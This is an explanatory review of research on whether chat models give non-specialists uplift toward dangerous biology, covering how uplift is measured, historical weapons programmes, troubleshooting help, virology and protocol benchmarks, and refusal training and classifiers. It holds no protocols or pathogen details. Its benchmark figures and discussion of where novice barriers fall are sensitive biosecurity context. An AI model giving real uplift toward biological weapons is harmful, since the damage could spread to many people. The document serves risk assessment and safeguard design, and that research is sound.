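# Chat Models and Pandemic Risk: Can They Help Non-Specialists with Dangerous Biology, and How Do Safeguards Respond?

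## What is uplift, and why is it feared in biology?

Chat models are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models. These learn from vast amounts of text, including scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions about biology. Although chat models were not designed specifically for biology, they can explain a research paper, help plan an experiment and suggest why one failed.

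Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same research, methods and advice that help people develop vaccines could also help somebody start an epidemic. The worry is that a chat model might bring a non-specialist (someone with little or no laboratory training) closer to causing a pandemic than they could have got alone. Developers respond mainly with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and with classifiers, separate systems that read prompts and answers (or the model's internal signals) and block or flag dangerous content. Both safeguards have to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, which is often difficult in biology. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges this difficulty in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a post about one of its 2026 models.

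The concern took shape in June 2023, when Soice, Rocha and colleagues published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* The paper describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without a scientific background were asked to find out whether they could get chatbots to help non-experts cause a pandemic. The exercise tested what the chatbots would produce, but it had no comparison group using a search engine to show how far the students would have got without them.

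A year and a half later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) still found the research nascent and often speculative, and judged that the models of that time posed no immediate risk. But in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with a basic technical education develop biological weapons. A year later, it assessed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift".

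### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply the idea to harm: they want to know the marginal increase in a user's ability to do damage, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They write it as a ratio:

*U* = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

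A *U* of 1 means that the model adds nothing. Suppose novices with a search engine get 20 per cent of an assignment right and novices with a chat model get 60 per cent. Then *U* is 3. A rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent gives the same ratio, so readers also need the two scores. If nobody succeeds without the model, *U* has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a "novel-capability flag" which calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, one lucky success in the comparison group would make *U* finite and remove the flag.

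A correct answer from a model does not establish uplift. The person might have found the same answer in a textbook within ten minutes. Or they might not understand it, be unable to tell it from the wrong answer just before it, or need help with a different step. Yet much safety testing assesses only the answer. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Google evaluation in which experts judged whether its models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, but nobody tried to use the answers. Red-teaming, in which testers try to coax forbidden output from a model, usually ends once harmful output appears, and testers rarely report what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

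They propose a trial with at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model. The model-only condition helps show how much of the model's ability people fail to use. Suppose novices with ordinary tools score 20, the model by itself scores 80, and novices with the model score 60. Uplift is threefold, but the novices still score a quarter lower than the model does by itself. More practised users might lose less, in which case the measured uplift would understate what the model offers them.

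A study has to assign access to the model at random, because people who choose to use one may be keener or more skilled to begin with, and would then do better for reasons unrelated to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this general case and adds that even a randomised trial can go wrong, for instance when members of the comparison group quietly use a model anyway.

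Researchers disagree about the standard of evidence for such trials. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they ask for trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety (their example is fivefold), at the conventional significance level of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which protects better against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss in a trial of a given size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis tests for these studies in favour of detailed description of how the AI helps. Vaccaro and colleagues' priorities seem right for a developer about to release a model, because the developer can later remove a needless safeguard.

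The baseline also changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, points out that search engines increasingly include AI, and that volunteers in an internet-only group can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Some researchers therefore try to limit the comparison group to the online resources available in 2023. When the comparison is with today's web, each new model may add little to the last one, even as the total help available to a novice keeps growing.

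Organisations also define uplift differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a critical threshold as help that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker would need. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 describes significant uplift as capabilities that the person "could not find anywhere else". A model that only halved the time needed could meet the Forum's description but not Anthropic's. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI has used "uplift" for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which does not measure people's performance.

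*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* observes that it would be highly unethical to test end to end whether volunteers could make a biological weapon. Every figure for uplift, however uplift is defined, therefore comes from a substitute task, and someone has to argue that the task resembles making a real weapon.

### Why pandemics get special attention

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. These weapons differ in how far their harm can spread. A toxin is a poison that does not reproduce, so its harm is limited by the amount the attacker makes and spreads. Some pathogens multiply inside their victims but rarely pass between people, so their harm is mostly limited to those exposed in the release. A transmissible pathogen has no such limit,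 because each victim can infect others.

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads with the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. If it is 2, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. If it is 0.5, the outbreak dies out after an expected total of two cases (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but a number above 1 can turn a local crime into a pandemic. One of the main reasons Anthropic gives for its attention to biology is that the effects of an attack with a virus could spread far beyond the first target.

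An event that almost everyone considers unlikely still attracts interest because expected harm is probability multiplied by damage. If an event that kills ten million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, it causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, as many as a disaster that is certain to kill 10,000 people every year. The argument's weakness is that these numbers are invented and nobody can supply real ones. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll drops to ten deaths a year. The calculation is therefore a good reason to find out how much chat models change the odds, but it can't be used to estimate the odds themselves. Anthropic classes the subject among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and says its own staff debate the size of the risk.

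### What has kept such attacks rare

An attacker has to want a pandemic, which very few people do, and keep wanting one even when easier ways of killing are available. They need to know what to do and have the skill to do it. They also need materials, a suitable place to work, and enough time to fail and try again. And they have to do all this without suppliers, colleagues, neighbours or the police noticing.

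If there were seven such barriers, independent of one another, and each stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in 128 would get past them all. A tool that removed one barrier would raise that to one in 64. But if that barrier had stopped 99 attempts in 100, removing it would multiply the chance of success by 100. A large part of the argument over chat models is therefore about which barrier stops the most attempts. Real barriers are also not independent, since patience can make up for some lack of skill and secrecy makes almost everything else harder.

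Anthropic believes that cheaper and more standardised laboratory supplies have lowered the material barriers in recent years. If so, knowledge and skill matter more. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, for example in a paper, a textbook or a protocol (the written plan of a laboratory procedure). But most outsiders cannot follow the published virology literature because of its jargon, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

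Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice or from colleagues and seldom write down. Iris Hunger (2007), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it the knowledge one needs "to turn a recipe into a cake". Professionals can lack it too. *A little knowledge* (2014), a *Nature* editorial on expertise that passes by direct contact, describes how physicists in Moscow reported measurements of sapphire quality in the 1980s and 1990s that laboratories in Britain and the United States could not reproduce. The failure bred mistrust on both sides. Specialists disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against a determined novice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, both warn against relying on it.

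### Past weapons programmes

The belief that tacit knowledge matters rests largely on history. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biodefence, studied former weapons programmes for her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) and found that information and expertise did not guarantee success. Success also depended heavily on how a programme organised its work, who managed it and whether its scientists could talk to one another. Her 2015 book of the same title covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released a chemical nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

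*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book and includes a reply from its author. The cases suggest that money and documents are not enough to build a biological weapon. The Soviet Union started 20 years before the United States but had achieved only about as much by the 1960s. It then secretly expanded its programme, in breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but despite heavy spending it never produced a weapon from a genetically engineered agent. Secrecy isolated its institutes from one another, and some staff falsified results. Iraq preferred loyal party members to competent scientists and never had a working weapon. South Africa gave its scientists complete freedom, which the director used to enrich himself.

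Aum Shinrikyo is the most relevant case for small groups. It had enough resources, and a long enough period of stability, that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares it to a state, but its repeated attempts to develop biological weapons failed. The group lost practical know-how when fear of discovery led it to move its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. As a parallel from legitimate science, Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, recalls a controversial virology experiment that took a large team ten years to prepare and another four to carry out, but was published as an eight-page article.

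Forecasts that ignored all this have done badly. Amesh Adalja recalls in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) that an American commission predicted in 2008 that there would be an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. Alarm may also have done some harm. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy head of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group took an interest in these weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

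The record covers only five programmes, so it is unclear how well it applies to someone trying to start a pandemic. Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers, also objects that the book never settles what counts as success. Armies wanted weapons that would strike a chosen target, act predictably and spare their own troops. Someone who wants only mass death does not need any of this, so the task may be easier for them than the American and Soviet militaries' disappointing results suggest. Hymans points to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, which he thinks might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an agent is not yet a weapon, and that her standard was a device able to cause mass casualties when delivered. Her reply settles the definition, but it does less to address the worry that an agent could kill many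 people without being made into such a device.

The failures she documents were also largely organisational, caused by fear, rivalry and teams that could not share what they knew. A lone novice avoids those problems but has no experienced colleagues to learn from. Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014, long before chat models could offer advice, that information and communications technology had already removed some of the protection that tacit knowledge gives.

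## How could a chat model help someone without laboratory training?

A chat model could take over part of the role that experienced colleagues play for a beginner. In an early list, Sandbrink (2023), *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, suggested that a model might teach the subject, help with planning, give step-by-step instructions and work out why an experiment failed. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, gives much the same list. None of this help is specific to biology. Sandbrink also looked ahead to AI systems that direct laboratory robots, and he called the risks he described largely speculative.

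### The kinds of help

A beginner who wonders why dough rises can find plenty of research, but food scientists write it for other food scientists. A chat model can restate a paper in everyday words, define each term and answer follow-up questions. Sandbrink thinks models could teach better than search engines because they can combine many sources, explain things at the reader's level and bring up things the reader did not know to ask about. Beginners may gain most from this unrequested advice, since someone who has never heard of gluten won't search for it. But in 2023 he still considered it an open question whether models did teach better.

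A model can also turn a goal, such as a loaf by Saturday lunchtime, into a shopping list and a timetable. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models can write a detailed protocol suited to the reader's level of knowledge within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. That saves the expert time, but a beginner would otherwise have followed existing instructions. The model therefore adds little where good instructions are plentiful, as they are for bread, and more where the only written version assumes years of training.

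Recipes are also written for a standard kitchen. Suppose a beginner has a cold kitchen, a weak oven and only wholemeal flour. Each difference calls for a change to the recipe, and the changes affect one another. No recipe covers every combination, but a model can rewrite the plan to account for all three. Bakers could easily put much of the tacit knowledge involved into words if someone asked. Sandbrink thought that models could supply this kind of knowledge in laboratories too, but that muscle memory, such as the feel of using a pipette, might remain a barrier.

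A beginner whose bread comes out flat and dense can describe the loaf to a chat model, or send a photograph, and ask what went wrong. AISI tests models on similar problems in the laboratory, such as contamination or a puzzling instrument reading, using pictures and questions worded as a novice would ask them. It found that their answers were far worse than a PhD student's until mid-2025, when models first outperformed its human experts.

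A model might also help people to keep going. A project that lasts for weeks brings boredom and setbacks, and a model is available at any hour to break the next day's work into smaller tasks. The evidence is thin. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About half had chat models as well as the internet. In each group, 64 people met the attendance standard, and the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. But the organisers paid everyone by the hour, so the trial is weak evidence about whether a model would stop an unpaid person working alone from giving up.

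In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices (people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments) working at a computer. Those who used models wrote answers that showed more confidence and gratitude, but also more frustration. The researchers tentatively suggest that models take over tedious work but produce long text that is hard to read.

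A model could have an effect before any work starts by making a laboratory feat look more achievable. Sandbrink points out that more people may then attempt it. If twice as many people try and each is twice as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes quadruples. But the extra people might be less able or less committed than those who would have tried anyway, in which case the number would rise by less.

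People may misjudge which kind of help benefits them most. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 93.5 per cent of the novices with models used them for research and 80.5 per cent used them to get direct answers to key questions. When asked what had been most useful, 35 per cent chose explanations of concepts, 25 per cent finding information and only 12 per cent spotting errors. Yet the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error rose by 37 percentage points with access to models, while independent explanation and research did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that error correction may better account for the gains. The finding is tentative, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for this increase runs from 6 to 67 points and the researchers used a language model to classify the responses.

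### Why troubleshooting differs from looking things up

A search engine returns documents that weren't written with the reader's particular problem in mind. The reader has to choose the search terms, pick a page and decide whether it applies. That works well for a question with one answer, such as the boiling point of water. A failure is harder to look up because the same symptom can have several causes. A dense loaf of bread, for example, may result from stale yeast, water hot enough to kill the yeast, a cool oven or dough that stood so long it collapsed.

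A web page might list all four causes. If they are equally likely and the baker tries one remedy a day, it takes two and a half days on average to find the one that works. A good adviser would first ask whether the dough ever rose. If it didn't, the yeast was probably stale or the water too hot. If it did, the trouble came later. Either way, two causes remain, and the average falls to a day and a half.

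A chat model can ask that question too, look at a photograph and change its advice after the next attempt. Anthropic likewise notes that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck in a complex and unfamiliar process. For the same reason, a test of factual knowledge can miss much of what matters in a laboratory. AISI considers knowledge alone far from enough for a model to match the support that a PhD researcher gives. The virology test that AI Frontiers describes is meant to be closer to laboratory work. Many of its questions come from practical problems that specialists had met in their own experiments, and its designers tried to make them hard to answer with Google.

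Before chat models, a person with a failed experiment usually needed help from a mentor, such as a supervisor or technician. Online forums offered some of the same help. Hong and colleagues let both groups in their trial read forums but not post on them, so the internet-only group couldn't ask questions there as a real novice could.

A mentor might also have asked what the work was for. Someone who follows a project for weeks can notice when the explanation does not fit, and can stop helping or tell somebody. The most tightly controlled biological laboratories also have formal checks. AI Frontiers, which argues for restricting access to expert-level virology advice, lists facility certification, security clearances, specialised training and medical surveillance. A chat model can ask about the purpose too, but it has little besides the conversation to check the answer against.

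### How small improvements add up

Most laboratory projects have several steps, and all of them have to work. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a project with five independent steps, each of which a novice has a 50 per cent chance of getting right. The chance of getting all five right is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or 3.1 per cent

If a model raises the chance at each step to 70 per cent, the result is:

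0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or 16.8 per cent

Each step has improved by a factor of 1.4, but the whole project has improved by a factor of 5.4. Modest help with every step can therefore matter more than a test of any one step would suggest.

A model's help raises the overall chance of success by a smaller factor when a person can try repeatedly. In another invented illustration, an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the person makes ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent. If a model doubles the chance per attempt to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one success rises to 89 per cent. That is only 1.4 times as high, because someone who makes ten attempts would probably have succeeded without the model. The model mainly saves time, since the average number of attempts needed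 falls from ten to five. Someone who can make only two attempts gains relatively more, with the chance of success rising from 19 to 36 per cent.

These sums can be very misleading because real steps, like the barriers to an attack, are not independent. A careful person tends to do well at all of them. Suppose half of all novices have a 90 per cent chance of success at every step and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average is still 50 per cent per step, but nearly 30 per cent of people now complete all five steps, instead of 3.1 per cent. In the extreme case, the people who pass one step also pass all the others. Raising the success rate at each step from 50 to 70 per cent then raises the overall rate by the same amount, a 1.4-fold gain instead of a 5.4-fold one.

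Something similar appears in real data from Hong and colleagues' trial. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the published success rates gives about 2 per cent for people with models and 1 per cent for people without. In fact, about 5 and 7 per cent completed all three. Part of the gap comes from the design, since participants had to succeed at one core task before they could attempt another. The totals are also very small, at four people with models and five without. But an estimate based on the separate tasks would have been too low for both groups and would have wrongly favoured the group with models.

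A single barrier that the model doesn't lower also limits the whole project. If four of the five steps become certain and the fifth stays at 5 per cent, the project has only a 5 per cent chance of success. The relative gain may still look large. If those four steps started at 50 per cent each, the overall chance would have risen from 0.3 to 5 per cent, a sixteenfold increase. For someone planning harm, the remaining barrier could be a lack of materials or manual skill. Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. A large gain in such a trial therefore does not show how much more likely the whole project is to succeed.

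The calculation ignores the time and materials lost in each failed attempt. A failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks of work and expensive supplies, and for somebody working in secret, every extra week and every extra order is another chance to be noticed. Attempts also aren't independent. A baker who doesn't know that the oven's thermometer is wrong may fail ten times in the same way. Good troubleshooting changes what the person does on the next attempt, so it may be more useful than the simple calculation implies.

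### Why novices get less from a model than experts could

A chat model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. An experienced baker who reads that a loaf needs ten tablespoons of salt will assume a mistake, but a beginner may add the salt. Sandbrink expected in 2023 that such errors would probably disappear as models improved, yet novices in the 2025 laboratory trial still received wrong advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, judge its quality or know what to ask next, whereas experts can check a suggestion against what they already know and ask a more precise question. The trial included no experts, so this difference remains a hypothesis.

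Failing to catch a model's errors matters more in projects with more steps. In an invented example, a model gives correct advice on 80 per cent of steps. A novice who follows all of it would get correct advice on all five steps of a project 33 per cent of the time. An expert using the same model who catches and corrects half the errors would be right on 90 per cent of steps, and on all five 59 per cent of the time.

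In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83 per cent of novices with models tried to verify the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They were still badly overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they scored about 45 per cent on average, compared with about 35 per cent for equally confident people without models. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On a written test, a novice may therefore do best to accept whatever the model suggests. That is riskier in a laboratory, where one wrong instruction can ruin every later step.

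Beginners also ask vague questions. "Why did my bread go wrong?" leaves out almost everything a baker would want to know, and beginners tend to supply the details one at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects the answers by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

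In one of the study's examples, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too early will say three hours and then have to correct itself. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models performed on average 39 per cent worse when the information arrived in pieces. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, offer a full solution too soon and then rely on it too heavily.

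The tasks involved programming and writing, not laboratory work, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The simulated user also always supplied every necessary fact eventually, which real beginners may not do, so Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the lost performance to a gap between what users say and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. A program that rewrote users' messages to make their aims clearer recovered much of that performance. If this explanation is right, developers could make models more useful to novices just by improving how the models handle questions.

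Some facts never come up because the beginner doesn't realise they matter. In a parallel case from medicine, described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues gave an older version of ChatGPT the kind of incomplete questions people ask when they try to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged the answer correct in only 31 per cent of 94 cases, and the two groups agreed 34 per cent of the time. The non-experts, it seems, often could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

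People with some training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. We can't tell how much of the difference between the two studies is due to training, because they used different tasks and neither compared novices with experts using the same model on the same problem.

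The evidence is mixed on whether using a model more helps novices succeed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, although 40 per cent never uploaded an image. Neither heavier use nor more images predicted success in the one task with enough successes to analyse. But AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

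The two findings may not conflict. Hong and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.39 for heavier use (above 1 means better odds of success), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so their data are consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. The researchers also did not randomly assign how much each person used the model. Keen participants could have both used it more and done better, while others may have used it more because they were struggling. Everyone in the trial had only four hours of training in using chat models, and the researchers think more proficient novices might have benefited more.

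## Can chat models troubleshoot laboratory work as well as specialists?

A chat model can help a novice troubleshoot laboratory work only if its advice is good. Researchers usually test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, given to the model on its own and to specialists. By 2026 the best models had outscored the specialists on most written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. It is much less clear how dangerous that makes the models.

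### The Virology Capabilities Test

The non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It has 322 questions, many with an image, about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to AI Frontiers, 57 virologists helped develop the test. They wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work, aiming for what the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* calls "Google-proof" questions. The test concentrates on dual-use methods, and SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

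Each question describes a laboratory scenario and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, a person or model has to pick every true statement and no false ones. This marking is harsh, and it means a moderate advantage in knowledge can double the score. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26 per cent. For someone who judges each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 53 per cent.

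A virologist who has spent ten years on one family of viruses may never have used the techniques needed to study another. The researchers therefore gave each expert only questions from the expert's own specialties, leaving out any that the expert had written or reviewed. If every expert had answered the whole test, they would probably have scored lower, and the models might have outscored them through broad but shallow knowledge.

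The 36 experts who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent, even though they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. On questions matched to each expert's specialties, o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts, or about 34 of the 36. GPT-4o, a weaker model that OpenAI had released a year earlier, beat 53 per cent. Assuming six statements per question, the experts' average corresponds to judging 78 per cent of statements correctly, and o3's score to 87 per cent. So o3 got about twice as many questions right, but its advantage on individual statements was smaller.

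Newer models have since surpassed those scores. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put that model at about 54 per cent. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 55.8 per cent for its newest model, while SecureBio's own run of a pre-release version produced 57.8 per cent, the highest score SecureBio had seen. The best model still gets more than four in ten questions wrong under this marking.

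Part of the difference between the two Astra figures may come from how each tester counts refusals. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 10. It scores 50 per cent if refusals count as failures, 56 per cent if they are left out, and 60 per cent if they count as successes. OpenAI counted refusals as failures to get 55.8 per cent, while SecureBio left them out to get 57.8 per cent. OpenAI also gives a figure of 63.1 per cent, which counts refusals as successes, as a cautious upper limit on what the model could do if it always answered. No correction helps much when refusals are frequent. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 per cent of a related SecureBio test on human pathogens, and the questions it did answer may not have been typical.

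### Tests that use laboratory protocols

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. Its designers took published protocols, added a serious error to each, described the disappointing result and asked how to fix the procedure. In the original multiple-choice form, o3 scored 78 per cent in April 2025, while human experts averaged 79 per cent. On BioLP-bench, a harder test, another OpenAI model from that spring scored 34 per cent, while experts averaged 38 per cent. At that time, the models were ahead of specialists in virology but slightly behind on common laboratory protocols.

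OpenAI uses 108 of the ProtocolQA questions, rewritten so that the model has to supply its own answer. It considers the result alongside those from the VCT and two tests of its own. One, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Some of the answers are meant to be known only to people who have tried the procedure. The other, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about 52 protocols that scientists with PhDs had used themselves. Any protocol that came from a publication had to differ from the published version in at least several steps, so that a model could not simply recall the original.

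For each test OpenAI sets a bar from the performance of human experts. GPT-6 Astra cleared three of the four, although one of those depends on how refusals count:

| Test | Experts' bar | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
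| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the gap between 63.3 and 90 per cent is 16 of the 60 questions. Without those questions, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is still above the bar. That bar is unusually high because it comes from the experts' most common answer to each question, and a group's most common answer tends to be more accurate than a typical member's.

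Each of the other three bars is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80 per cent of the group. A model can miss such a bar and still beat the typical specialist, so Astra's result on ProtocolQA does not show that it did worse than most of the 19 scientists who took the test. The groups are also small. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its bar depends heavily on the scores of two or three people.

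Models also fall short when adapting a protocol to a new experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, August 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols. A good answer has to fit the choices already made and account for the effects on later steps. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 59.2 per cent of the available marks, and the others scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. Taking the best of ten attempts did not bring the models close to full marks. SecureBio's scientists judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but that the work still needed human input because the model's judgement and perspective were limited.

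### The British government's tests

AISI uses its own question sets and publishes only summaries. In its December 2025 report, it found that models had overtaken its human experts at troubleshooting earlier that year, and that the best systems outperformed them by up to 90 per cent. If that figure is relative, a model would score 76 where the experts scored 40. On general questions about chemistry and biology, models passed the experts in 2024 and now outperform them by up to 60 per cent.

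The experts in AISI's comparison on those general questions were people with PhDs in biology or chemistry and "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Outscoring a policy specialist on a question about laboratory technique is less impressive than outscoring someone who does laboratory work. AISI gives the experts' score on the biology questions as 38 per cent in one place and says in another that biology PhD holders average 40 to 50 per cent.

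The findings on protocols are stronger evidence because AISI tested some of the protocols in a wet lab. In late 2024, it first saw models produce protocols that reviewers judged accurate, and AISI says later work has proved such protocols feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible virology protocol with a model as with the internet alone, though someone still has to carry out the protocol.

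### Which questions still tell models apart?

When every strong model answers a question correctly, the question no longer reveals which model is better. A benchmark on which this has happened to most questions is saturated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, use item response theory to find the questions that remain useful. Examiners use the same theory to check school and professional exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

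*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. If *a* is 1, a model two points above the difficulty has an 88 per cent chance and a model two points below has a 12 per cent chance. If *a* is 3, the chances are 95 per cent at one point above and 5 per cent at one point below.

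A question is most useful for measuring a model's ability when the model has about a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The information it provides is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a correct answer and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With *a* at 1, this is 0.25 when the chance is 50 per cent but only 0.02 when it is 98 per cent, so it takes about 13 of the easier questions to provide as much information as one well-matched question. Questions that every model gets wrong are equally uninformative, and some may have a faulty answer key.

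An average score can hide how much models differ on hard questions. If a benchmark has 80 questions that every model can answer and 20 hard ones, an older model that solves 4 of the hard questions scores 84 per cent, and a newer model that solves 12 scores 92 per cent. The improvement looks small, although the newer model solves three times as many hard questions.

Ellison and colleagues find that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative. A frontier of tasks still separates models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk. That relevance is an assumption, because item response theory can measure how hard a question is for models but not how hard the corresponding step would be for an attacker. A novice might also need the answer to a question that every model gets right, even though the question can't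 be used to rank models.

### What a high score leaves open

The format of the questions can change the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* that when OpenAI released o3, it ran the VCT with only one correct option per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio later required models to select every true statement, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, but the easier format may well have hidden real progress. The 59 per cent scores also can't be compared fairly with the experts' 22.1 per cent, because the experts took the harder format.

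ProtocolQA shows the same thing. GPT-6 Astra is a far stronger model than o3, yet it scored 41 per cent on the open-ended questions in 2026, whereas o3 had scored 78 per cent on multiple-choice questions. The open-ended format is closer to real use, because a person whose experiment has failed has no list of explanations that includes the right one. Open-ended answers are also harder to mark. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark written laboratory instructions, and concluded that the accuracy of the model's marking needed more rigorous study. Marking is even less certain in tests that draw on real work. *K-Bench* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which designers give up a clean answer key to get closer to scientific practice.

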